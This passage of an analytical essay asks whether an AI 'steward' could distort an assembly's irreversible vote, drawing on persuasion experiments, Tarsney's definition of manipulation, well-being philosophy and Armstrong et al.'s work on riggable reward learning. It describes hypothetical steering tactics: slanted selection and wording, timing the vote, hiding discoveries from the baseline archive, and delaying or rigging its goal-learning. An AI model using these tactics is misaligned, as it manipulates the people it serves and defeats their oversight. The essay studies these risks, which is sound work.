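The model may be hard to apply outside simple cases. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion that relates the model to persuasive AI, one contributor expects that listing every possible state of the world is practically impossible in most cases. The judge has to consider only guilt and innocence, but the members would have to consider every way that a colony, or fifty years of waiting, might turn out. They would probably get most of that list from the steward, and they can't assign a probability to something nobody has mentioned. So the difficulty limits the members' ability to protect themselves at least as much as it limits the steward.

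### Order, wording, timing and trust

The order of a briefing can affect a decision because members run out of time, and what they read first affects what they ask about next. Order would make no difference if they read everything, remembered it and weighed it correctly. If the briefing opens with radiation, they will probably spend the first week asking about radiation. The steward could answer every question truthfully, and members could still spend only an hour, on the last afternoon, discussing the kind of society that settlers might build.

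In conversation, the steward could present information in a different order to each member. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review research on persuasion by language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They point out that such a system could hold back an argument until it knew enough about someone to present it effectively. It could also shape which options that person thinks are available.

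Wording can make the same fact sound important or trivial. Suppose fifty years of research would reduce the chance of a colony dying out from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The steward could say that waiting halves the risk, that it lowers the risk by one percentage point, or that 98 per cent of colonies would survive even if the ships left now. All three statements are true, but none gives both the 2 per cent and the 1 per cent figures, so a careful member would have to notice the omission each time and ask about it.

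The timing of a close vote can decide its outcome, even without new information. Suppose 48 per cent of a large assembly favour waiting, and each day this figure rises or falls by one point with equal probability. If the members vote on the thirtieth day, the chance of a majority for waiting is 29 per cent. Now suppose the steward can call the vote on any of those thirty days by declaring that the members have deliberated for long enough. If it does so as soon as waiting has a majority, the chance of a vote to wait doubles to 58 per cent. It would be hard to object to the declaration, because sound deliberation needs enough time but no particular number of days is right.

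Trust in the steward makes all of this more effective, and that trust can be reasonable. Suppose the steward has been right on 95 per cent of comparably hard questions and now tells the assembly that it favours waiting. A member who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that waiting was better should raise her estimate to about 83 per cent, before hearing any arguments. But the steward earned its record on questions that people could eventually check, such as whether an epidemic would spread or a bridge would hold. Nobody will know for centuries whether settling was wise, and the steward may be less reliable on questions of that kind.

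Trust also affects how members interpret the steward's silence. If they believe it would tell them anything important, they will take the absence of a warning as evidence that there is nothing to warn them about. A steward with a better record can therefore influence them more by leaving something out.

### Experiments on current systems

Researchers have measured how far current language models can move people's opinions, though most of these experiments don't separate true claims from false ones. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers told the models which side to argue for and randomly assigned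 them one of eight persuasion strategies.

The most effective strategy was to instruct models to give people facts and evidence. Models with this instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion, whereas tailoring the conversation to the individual added only about 0.4 points in total.

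The team also used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 of the models' claims, and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The most persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. For example, when the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming any more persuasive. This suggests that a system doesn't have to lie to be persuasive. Since about a fifth of all the claims were inaccurate, though, we can't tell from the study how persuasive a completely accurate system would be.

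The study also included a real version of the selection example. The researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn, it compared at least twelve replies and sent the one it rated highest. This increased the effect of the open-source models by 2.3 points, but increased the effect of the leading commercial models by only about 0.6. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies may have been too similar for selection to make much difference. These gains are much closer to the 2 points that remain in the selection example after all three corrections than to the original 31.

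Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

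Forty-three of the debaters were coached for eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations, but they improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Normally it sent replies of about 300 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

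The AI seems to have won mainly by making more claims. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false. The assembly's reading limit would protect its members from volume, but it would help less against a steward that was better than any human at choosing what goes into the few hundred pages they read.

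In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. (Clark, in *Import AI 462*, cites 10.8 pence, the figure in the paper's first version.) But five to ten months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. The effect on donations had also disappeared by a follow-up a few months later.

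In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with questions about public policy, investments and health supplements. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A third group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to an AI.

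In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8 per cent when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's minds about policy, and on most measures both did better than the cards. In the other domains the manipulative instructions sometimes helped, for example by making the model better at strengthening people's existing views on investments and at reversing their views on supplements. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief. A certifier who counted manipulative tactics in the steward's messages would therefore learn little about how far the steward had moved the vote.

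### Whether extraordinary persuasion is possible

These results don't show that an AI could talk people into anything. Jones and Bergen note that advertisers, political campaigns and governments have long refined their methods, so AI may have little to add. They also suggest that AI-written arguments for opposing sides might cancel out. The AI beat experts in the 2026 experiments, which weakens the first claim, but its lead was about five points and came mainly from volume.

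There are other reasons for doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues mention influential theories that put firm psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. They also found that models trained with ten times as much computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive. If that trend continued, a million times as much would add less than 10 points. Most people also won't sit through long, fact-heavy political conversations unless someone pays them.

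But the steward doesn't need to be extraordinarily persuasive to decide a close vote. If 48 of a hundred members favour waiting, it has to change only three minds. It also matters less here that the effects fade. If the steward leads the assembly to vote for settlement, the ships will have gone by the time members drift back to their old views ten months later. Members of an assembly have also agreed to listen, and the steward can talk to them for months. Another AI would cancel out the steward's arguments only if it were comparable and argued the other side.

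The steward would also have advantages that the AI systems in these experiments lacked. The persuaders in the 2026 study were strangers to the people they talked to, and the study notes that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. The members may have relied on the steward all their lives. It might also have supplied most of what they know from other sources. If a think tank, a newspaper and a member's own staff all get their analysis from the steward, their three reports in favour of waiting look independent but reflect one opinion.

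A sceptic could answer that governments already depend on experts who know much more than they do and who sometimes have biases or interests of their own. These experts influence decisions but don't usually control them. The comparison is fair as long as politicians can ask a rival expert, follow the main arguments and see how earlier advice turned out. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people would keep these protections, rather than how persuasive an AI could become. An assembly that got all its information from the steward would have lost most of them.

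On this evidence, a steward could probably swing a close vote on an unfamiliar question, but there is little reason to think it could persuade people to accept something they know well to be false. Knowing more about an issue gives only limited protection. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Few members of the settlement assembly will know much about settling other star systems beyond what the steward has told them.

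We can't infer from tests on current systems how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. The tests measured what particular models achieved in short text conversations, and a more capable system might persuade people in a different way. For instance, tailoring arguments to individuals adds little today, but this may be because current models can't predict individuals very well. A superintelligence might also do little better than current systems, since people would still read at the same speed and forget at the same rate.

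The experiments also provide little evidence about a steward that means well. The researchers told their models to change people's minds, so the results show how well a system can persuade when it tries, not how much it would steer people if its job were to inform them. The fact-checkers assessed only the claims the models made. To study selection, they would also need to know which true and relevant facts the models left out. Researchers might be able to identify those omissions for a familiar question of British policy, but for the settlement vote they would probably have to ask the steward what it had left out.

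## Finding a baseline for an undistorted decision

Calling a vote distorted means comparing it with a *baseline*, the decision the assembly would have made if nothing had distorted it. Without a baseline, a certifier might measure how far the steward moved the members but couldn't tell whether it moved them towards a decision of their own or away from it. The obvious candidates are what the members would decide with no steward, what they would decide with full information, and what they would endorse after reflection.

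Suppose that without a briefing, 60 of the assembly's hundred members would vote to settle, but only 25 do after the steward tells them that the ships' shielding will probably fail. The steward has changed 35 votes, but this hardly looks like distortion, since the members needed to know about the shielding. If the baseline were the vote without the steward, the steward could avoid distorting anything only by keeping quiet. Byrnes raises this problem for proposals to penalize an AI whenever people end up wanting something different from what they would have wanted if it had done nothing. One reply is to count only changes in what people ultimately care about, not changes of plan. Learning that a shop is closed changes someone's afternoon but not her values, and learning about the shielding is similar. This reply doesn't help much with a member who arrives unsure whether it matters to her that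 distant descendants live as she does, because she may make up her mind as a result of the briefing.

A "no steward" baseline is also vague. If the steward had stayed silent about this vote, the members would still have relied on everything it had taught them earlier. If it had never existed, there might be no ships to vote on. Anyone formally comparing an outcome with what would have happened had the agent not acted has to choose between such cases.

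Asking people afterwards whether they endorse their decision doesn't work either. As Byrnes points out, a successfully brainwashed person will be glad of it. Preferences can also depend on the choice itself. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, considers someone who knows that if she marries she will prefer being unmarried, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married. Settlement could produce the opposite pattern, with settlers coming to love their new worlds and those who waited equally glad they did. The assembly's members would then endorse their vote whichever way it went, so their endorsement couldn't show that the steward hadn't influenced it. People have to reflect on the decision before they start living with the result.

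### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, combines information, reflection and endorsement in a definition that he hopes people can test. A statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move the listener's behaviour further from what she would endorse under *semi-ideal conditions*. She is in those conditions if she has been shown all available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given how hard the choice is. He defines deception in the same way, but for beliefs instead of behaviour.

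For beliefs, we can measure "further" exactly. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the shielding will fail, and would put it at 50 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. A statement that tends to raise her estimate to 40 per cent isn't deceptive. A statement that tends to lower it to 10 per cent is deceptive, and so is one that tends to raise it to 90 per cent, because it would leave her 40 points from her semi-ideal estimate, and she started 30 points away. Tarsney's test for choices is simpler. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make her choose an option that she would consider worse, under semi-ideal conditions, than the one she would have chosen if the speaker had left her alone.

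The conditions are only *semi*-ideal because they are weaker than the ones philosophers usually imagine. The person has seen the information humanity has available, for instance on the public internet, rather than everything that is true. She has limited time, and she may reason badly or fail to draw the right conclusions from what she has seen. Tarsney wants conditions that researchers could create, or nearly create, so that they can observe what people decide. Nobody can observe what a perfectly informed and rational person would choose, so he thinks a standard built on such a person would invite paternalism.

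Tarsney asks what a member in the semi-ideal position would *endorse* for her actual self, which can differ from what she would do in that position. A fully briefed member would have no reason to vote for another year of study, because she has already done the studying. She might still think another year of study is the right choice for her actual self, who has not.

The definition leaves out the speaker's mental states, partly because people disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs or intentions, and which ones. Tarsney's main reason is that a system that can talk voters into supporting an authoritarian politician is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. This makes a certifier's job easier, because nobody needs to find out why the steward wrote the briefing it did, but it also means that a steward's good intentions don't count in its favor.

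Tarsney also refuses to measure influence against what is objectively true or good. A system that aimed to give people rational beliefs might hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to keep them rightly confident in vaccines, and one that aimed at good choices might exaggerate the benefits of exercise. Separating kindly deception from malign deception would require contested judgments about rationality and value, and the system would end up promoting the views of its developers or regulators. In the settlement case, the steward thinks it knows the right answer, so an objective standard would bring back the problem that process-based deference was meant to avoid.

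Under this definition, the winning briefing doesn't manipulate the members into waiting if they would endorse waiting under semi-ideal conditions, even though the steward picked every argument for its effect. The same holds if the steward invents a fault in the engines and the members vote to wait because of it. The steward has deceived them about the engines, but it hasn't manipulated them about settling if they would have endorsed waiting anyway. This is a reasonable result for Tarsney, who wants to protect people from being led astray. But a certifier who wants to know whether the members decided for themselves needs a further condition on how they reached their decision.

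To apply the definition, evaluators would compare what people choose on their own, what they choose after hearing from the AI, and what they endorse in the best available approximation to semi-ideal conditions. Tarsney thinks this would take thousands of hours for a single model and isn't realistic at scale, which is one reason he also proposes automated defensive systems. Thousands of hours would be a small effort for one irreversible vote, but it would still be difficult to establish what people endorse in semi-ideal conditions.

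### The steward as editor of the baseline

Tarsney wrote about language models that learned most of what they know from human records, which people can use to check the models. The steward has written many of its civilization's records itself and knows them all well, so it would be the natural choice to put the civilization's members in semi-ideal conditions.

Suppose the relevant archive runs to ten million pages. A member reading forty pages an hour, for two thousand hours a year, would need 125 years to read it all. The organizers could make a serious attempt at semi-ideal conditions by setting aside a comparison group and giving each person six months and 10,000 pages, but the group would still see only a thousandth of the archive. If the steward selects those pages, the evaluators will be comparing the effects of a short briefing by the steward with those of a long one. A steward that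 steered both groups the same way would pass this test easily. A steward could also fail it after giving a fair short briefing, if the long one happened to be slanted.

The word "available" causes a separate difficulty. Suppose the steward has discovered that the shielding will fail and has told nobody. The discovery isn't available to humanity, so members in semi-ideal conditions wouldn't know about it and might well endorse settling. By that standard, a briefing that encourages them to settle moves them nowhere they wouldn't want to go. The steward has protected itself by keeping the fact out of the archive. (Saying nothing isn't a statement either, so on a strict reading the definition doesn't cover the silence at all.)

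The obvious way to close the loophole is to count everything the steward knows as available. But then only the steward could say what the conditions include, and researchers could no longer place people in those conditions and observe them. Tarsney's definition was attractive because applying it required neither reading minds nor exceptional wisdom, and this change comes close to requiring both.

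### Full information has no single presentation

Even an honest editor with unlimited time would face a problem that philosophers of well-being have argued over since the 1980s. Many of them wanted to say that a person's good depends on her desires, but not that everything she wants is good for her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the standard example of someone who wants a strong drug because he doesn't know its long-term effects. The usual fix is to look at what he would want if he were informed.

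Richard Brandt's version is the closest to Tarsney's. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that, for Brandt, a thing is good if a person would still desire it after what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, she repeatedly and vividly represents to herself every item that could affect her desires, drawing on the accepted science of her day, other publicly accessible evidence and the principles of logic. Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in different ways, and that what the person ends up wanting may depend on which one she uses.

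"What a member would want if informed" may not pick out any one desire. Suppose she knows that one colony in fifty will die out. She could picture this as fifty dots with one of them dark, or as the last winter of the colony that fails. Both pictures are vivid and accurate, but she may want to settle if she dwells on the dots and not if she dwells on the winter. If she pictures both, it matters how long she spends on each and which she pictures last. More information won't help, because she already knows the fact and the only question is how to think about it.

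Peter Railton's standard is more demanding than Brandt's. He holds that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of herself would want her actual self to want. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable, and Rosati (1995) attacks it in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. As Shemmer summarizes their shared argument, being fully informed about a possible life includes knowing what it is like to live it. To compare a devout life with a secular one, a person would have to know each from the inside. But nobody can occupy both points of view at once, because each excludes the other.

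She might try the lives in turn. The LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's reply to this suggestion. If she remembers the lives she has already tried, the memories change what the next one is like. For example, a settler's granddaughter who has never seen Earth doesn't feel its absence as a visitor from Earth would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can experience it properly, but she makes a separate judgment from within each life, and the judgments may conflict. Somebody would have to combine them, and Sobel's critics haven't explained how in any detail.

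Defenders have several replies. According to the same post, Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* argues that a person with a good enough memory could appreciate viewpoints she no longer holds. The post itself argues that Sobel demands a judge who never makes mistakes, which no moral theory could supply, and that a judge who is usually right might be good enough. It also quotes the philosopher Mark Murphy, who suggests that a theory requiring less than full information might escape the criticism altogether.

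Tarsney's definition does require less. Nobody has to live as a settler to be in semi-ideal conditions, so the argument from Sobel and Rosati has less force against him than against Railton. It still has some force, because much of the assembly's decision is about what kinds of lives there will be, and a member who has read every available page may still not know what those lives are like. Velleman's point applies to Tarsney in full, because semi-ideal conditions require someone to present the information, and there is more than one way to present it.

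### When fair presentations agree

The lack of a neutral presentation may not matter much in practice, because a verdict can hold across all reasonable presentations. Suppose twenty editors each write a fair briefing, and twenty comparable groups each deliberate on one. If support for waiting comes out between 58 and 71 per cent, the presentation affects the size of the majority but not the decision. A vote to settle would then look suspicious, while a vote to wait could not be attributed to the briefing. *Agreement across presentations* can therefore serve as a baseline even if nobody can identify the one correct briefing. Whether separate assemblies could run such a comparison in practice is a separate question.

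Whether a verdict survives depends heavily on which presentations count as reasonable. If every accurate briefing counts, almost no verdict on a hard question will survive, since the selection example showed how far a steward might move a vote by choosing among accurate drafts. The rule for admitting briefings therefore has to rest on something other than their effects. It could require each briefing to give both options similar space and put the strongest objection to each in the main text, and the organizers could fix the rule before anyone predicts a vote. Such a rule will still admit some lopsided briefings, so it may be better to require the same verdict under nearly all admitted briefings rather than every one.

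Agreement can also have a bad cause, such as a shared influence that the comparison can't detect. Twenty editors who grew up on the steward's account of how earlier colonies failed would agree because of that account, like the think tank and the newspaper that both got their analysis from the steward.

Now suppose that support for waiting ranges from 44 to 57 per cent across fair briefings, so that some produce a vote to wait and others a vote to settle. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* discusses a parallel case, in which some of a person's well-informed selves would recommend one life and some another. The commenter suggests that the two lives are incomparable for her, and that a theory of well-being doesn't fail by declining to rank them, just as a definition of baldness shouldn't have to classify every head.

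This seems right about well-being, but it creates a problem for certification. If there is no single decision that the members would endorse under semi-ideal conditions, nothing the steward says can move them further from it. Tarsney's test is therefore inconclusive in exactly the cases where the steward's choice of briefing decides the vote. The steward could settle every such case in favour of waiting without manipulating anyone, as Tarsney defines it.

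The steward can't reject a vote to settle on the ground that informed people wouldn't have cast it, because some would have, and it can't defend a vote to wait just because informed people would cast it. It could truthfully report only that the members were informed and that the result depended on how someone informed them. The members might still want to act on such a vote, as people do after a close election, but they would have a good reason to take the choice of briefing away from anyone with a preference about the result, even if that meant picking it by lot.

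Shemmer imagines a man whose fully informed self has converted to a religion, though the information permitted the conversion without requiring it. The converted self wants the actual man to convert too, and the actual man can reasonably refuse. Shemmer proposes that advice from an informed self shouldn't count unless the actual person could in principle reasonably accept it. If that person can't follow the reasons, someone they reasonably trust must be able to. A doctor's patient can often find such a person, but for the assembly, the steward may be the only one who can follow the reasons.

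### Values that deliberation creates

So far the members' values have been fixed and only their information has varied. The philosopher David Enoch, whom *Against utilitarianism* quotes, gives a reason to wonder how much improving their information can help when their values aren't fixed. It makes sense to check a watch's batteries because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason (or at least not this one) to check. Similarly, it makes sense to improve the members' information about the shielding, which will hold or fail whatever they think. It's less clear what better information would help them get right when they ask whether a scattered humanity would be worth having. Many of them will have had no view on that before the assembly met, and will form one there partly from what the steward tells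 them.

A baseline drawn from people's old values would treat a change in those values as interference, though people often change their values for the better by thinking and talking. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Nora Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on how the change came about, not on whether the new values are good. That would be hard to judge fairly anyway, because a person's standards change along with her values.

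Ammann's examples all end with somebody loving jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks and goes to concerts until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Ammann thinks the two cases differ in self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is in between. He comes to love jazz after a recommendation system keeps playing him videos about it. Nobody coerces him, but he doesn't set out to change, and the system may exploit his habits.

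This criterion needs no baseline for how the members would have voted otherwise. A certifier could ask whether they chose what to look into, whether they could pause, and whether they ever turned the discussion in a direction the steward hadn't planned. Daniel's case is also encouraging, because it shows that a person can be changed by an experience he didn't fully understand in advance and still have brought about the change himself.

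But the criterion covers only whether people can correct their course, and a steward that answers every question helpfully might leave a member in control while supplying all the directions she considers. Most members will probably be more like Finley than like Daniel. One reader of Ammann's posts objected that the criterion is too strict, because a change can be acceptable even if the person can't turn back halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann accepted that her standard would rule out some good changes and preferred to keep it anyway. When a society is deciding whether to launch ships it can't recall, it matters a good deal that the deliberation stays reversible.

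Ammann's warning about blocked change counts against an overcautious steward. Such a steward could try to avoid shaping people's values by recording them at the start and holding every later decision to the record. Ammann fears that AI will do something like this by accident. Drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, she describes how an explicit measure narrows attention. A school that grades its students comes to focus on what the grades capture, and may stop noticing wisdom or curiosity. People normally correct an imperfect measure when they run into something valuable that it misses, but they can't if using the measure has led them to stop looking. A steward could ask the members to rate each option on survival, cost and scientific return, and then help them deliberate very well about those. Some members might then never discover that they would have cared about whether humanity should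 remain one people.

Byrnes doubts that any principled line separates good changes from bad ones. In his view, people's goals for the long-term future are underdetermined. People are still working out what they want, and their objection to manipulation partly expresses a hard-to-define preference about how they should work it out. He thinks the ordinary idea of manipulation depends on tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the press to Bob. But everyone's desires have earlier causes, and the better an observer can predict a person, the less use it has for the idea that her choice began with her. A steward that could predict the whole assembly would see each vote as the product of upbringing, mood and briefing, and would have no natural point at which to say the members' own contribution began.

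He considers using unlimited reflection as the baseline. Counsel would then move people towards what they would conclude with endless time in good circumstances, and manipulation would move them away from it. He thinks the idea is worth exploring but asks whether the result would be well defined, and whether a person given endless time might go mad. He also fears that an AI that respects social norms but aims for a particular outcome might shift the norms little by little until they allow that outcome, and call each step helpful advice.

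How serious this problem is depends on what the line between help and manipulation is for. Byrnes wants a concept exact enough to build into a superintelligence's motives and robust enough to hold when its other motives conflict with it. A certifier could manage with something rougher. A commenter on his essay argues roughly this, saying that separating help from manipulation takes a judgment call, but one humans can make with decent results. They plainly can for Daniel and Elsa. Byrnes's argument is a bigger problem for cases in between, like Finley's, where a well-meaning steward would usually operate. It is worse still if the people making the judgment learned from the steward what counts as manipulation.

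### Deliberative polls as a baseline

One could take a process that people already trust and use its results as the baseline, without having to define the undistorted decision. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) does this with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers of such a poll survey a random, representative sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. The change between the surveys is meant to show how the wider public's views would shift if people had the time and resources to think. Deliberative polls are fairly close to Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions, with the important difference that they have been run in practice.

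The researchers took 65 policy proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and how chatbots should behave from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 people in the US and assigned each one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters were assigned to discuss their topic with the model, and the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after their conversation. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Unlike in the persuasion experiments, the researchers did not tell the models to change anyone's mind.

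About 44 per cent of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a ten-point scale for the general political questions and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. Proposals tended to gain or lose support in the conversations as they had in the deliberative polls, and this association was statistically significant for both sets of questions. It didn't appear among the people who talked about travel, so it seems to come from discussing the issue and not just from using a chatbot or answering the survey twice. The six models had very similar effects, although participants liked some much more than others.

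The views of Democrats and Republicans moved 0.31 points closer together in the polls, but not in the conversations with the models. The overall spread of opinions narrowed in the polls and widened slightly after the conversations, though this widening wasn't significantly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have been more inclined than a fellow citizen with opposing views to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this.

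They read the main result as a sign that the models' influence was broadly desirable. It does count against the worry that these models were pulling opinion in directions that people who deliberate with each other would reject. But an association across 65 proposals only describes averages, so a model could match the polls on most proposals and depart sharply from them on a few. A steward that steered only one vote in fifty could score very well.

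Moving in the same direction also doesn't show that people changed their minds for the same sort of reason, as the researchers stress. A person might come to support a proposal because she heard an opponent answer her objections, or because a fluent machine listed eight facts in its favour. The researchers don't want developers to use the benchmark as a training target, and they allow that a model's answers could differ from a poll because the model was better informed, in which case marking it down would be a mistake. With a superintelligent steward this might happen often, and a certifier would have trouble telling better information from steering.

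Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because too much had changed since the last poll on it, and nobody has held a deliberative poll on settling other star systems. The assembly's organizers could hold one, but they would need briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that even in the Stanford polls, experts have to decide what goes into these materials, and that no one can do so from a neutral standpoint. Those experts were humans whom other experts could contradict. If the steward wrote the materials, its influence would be in the baseline too.

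## Formal tests of whether the steward steered the result

A certifier who can't tell how the members would have voted if left alone can still ask whether the odds of each result depended on what the steward did. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) makes this question precise for an artificial agent that learns its goal, for example from human feedback, while it is already acting on what it has learned. The agent tries to score as well as possible on whichever goal it ends up with, which gives it a reason to end up with an easy one, even though it isn't hostile and has no opinion about which goal it should have.

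The steward that wrote the winning briefing thought waiting was the right choice. A steward like Armstrong and colleagues' agent might have no view and want only to carry out the assembly's decision as well as it can. It would still have a reason to prefer that the assembly vote to wait, because it could be sure of carrying out that decision, whereas a colony might fail.

### A child who can choose whom to ask

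Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who can't decide between banking and medicine. She will ask one parent, who will give a definite answer, and adopt that answer as her goal. Banking is the easier career, so she scores 10 if her goal is to be a banker and 1 if her goal is to be a doctor. Whether she can steer the answer she gets depends on what she believes about her parents.

In the first case, she knows that her parents would give the same answer, and thinks it equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor". Whichever parent she asks, she learns something that was already true. This process is *uninfluenceable* because facts outside her control fix the result.

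In the second case, she thinks each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say, so her chance of hearing "banker" is one half whichever parent she asks. The process is *unriggable*, meaning that nothing she does changes the expected result, but it isn't uninfluenceable. If her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor", her goal depends on which of them she asks, though she doesn't know it.

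In the third case, she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father will say "doctor". The process is now *riggable*, because she chooses her own career when she chooses whom to ask.

For the steward, two fair briefings can take the place of the two parents. If both would lead to the same vote, the steward can only learn what that vote is. If they would lead to different votes but the steward can't predict which briefing leads to which vote, choosing a briefing is like tossing a coin. If it can predict this, it chooses the result when it chooses the briefing. The last two cases may differ only in how much the steward knows about the members. So as a steward gets better at predicting people, unriggable processes become riggable, even if the assembly's rules stay the same.

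### The definitions in symbols

Let *h* be the full record of what the agent did and observed, and let *R* be a goal it might end up with. A learning process is a rule that gives P(*R* | *h*), the probability of each goal given the record. Let π be the agent's policy, μ a world it might be in, and ξ its prior, meaning the probabilities it gives to the different worlds at the start. If there are only two possible goals, the process is unriggable when the sum

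Σₕ P(*h* | π, ξ) · P(*R* | *h*)

is the same for every policy π. This must also hold from every later point in the process, given what has happened so far. (For more than two goals, Armstrong and colleagues compare the average reward function that results, not the separate probabilities.)

The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule P(*R* | μ) that assigns goals directly to worlds, so that

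P(*R* | *h*) = Σ_μ P(*R* | μ) · P(μ | *h*, ξ).

The record matters on the right-hand side only as evidence about which world the agent is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that the judge's possible beliefs about the defendant average to 0.3 whatever the prosecutor investigates. Both definitions include the prior ξ, so the same rule can pass under one prior and fail under another.

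Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. But in the child's second case, when both parents would say "banker", the matching uninfluenceable process gives her a goal of one and a half times the banker's goal minus half the doctor's, which neither parent would recommend. A steward whose process passed the weaker test of unriggability might therefore not have discovered anything that anyone wants.

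### What a riggable process leads to

Suppose the child knows both answers, as in the third case, but asking her mother costs her a point whatever her goal is. She would score 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker if she asked her mother and 1 as a doctor if she asked her father, so she asks her mother. But asking her father would have earned her one more point under either goal. To get the easier goal, she has given up a point on every goal she might have had. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice if it pursues its learned goal optimally. They also prove that for any riggable process, some way of reassigning the goals would lead the agent to make one.

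The steward might do something similar with a costly briefing programme. Suppose a month of hearings would cost little and produce a vote to settle, while a year would produce a vote to wait but use up money that both the expedition and the fifty years of research need. A steward that finds waiting much easier to carry out would choose the year, and people on both sides would think the money wasted. A certifier could therefore look for costs that neither side had a reason to accept, although a steward could easily describe a year of hearings as thorough.

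Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents by trial and error on a grid of twelve squares. The agent scored 10 for reaching the money if its goal was to be a banker, and 1 for reaching the stethoscope if its goal was to be a doctor. It asked a parent by entering that parent's square, and it lost 0.1 every turn. The team compared this standard agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asked her, and treated the mother's answer as correct.

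When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the comparison agent went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The standard agent walked to the mother first and scored 9.5. It already knew what she would say, but her answer didn't count until she gave it. A steward in this position needs a certified vote before it can act, so it would put the assembly through months of hearings to get a vote it had already predicted, and the hearings would look like careful deliberation to an observer.

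When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent never asked them, so its goal remained an even mixture of the two possible goals. It could score 4.9 on that mixture by taking the money. Judged by the correct goal, it scored −0.1, while the comparison agent scored 0.9. Similarly, a steward that expected every possible assembly to vote for settlement could keep finding reasons not to convene one. The ships would stay where they were, and a certifier who examined only votes would have none to check.

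### Unbiased on average and still manipulated

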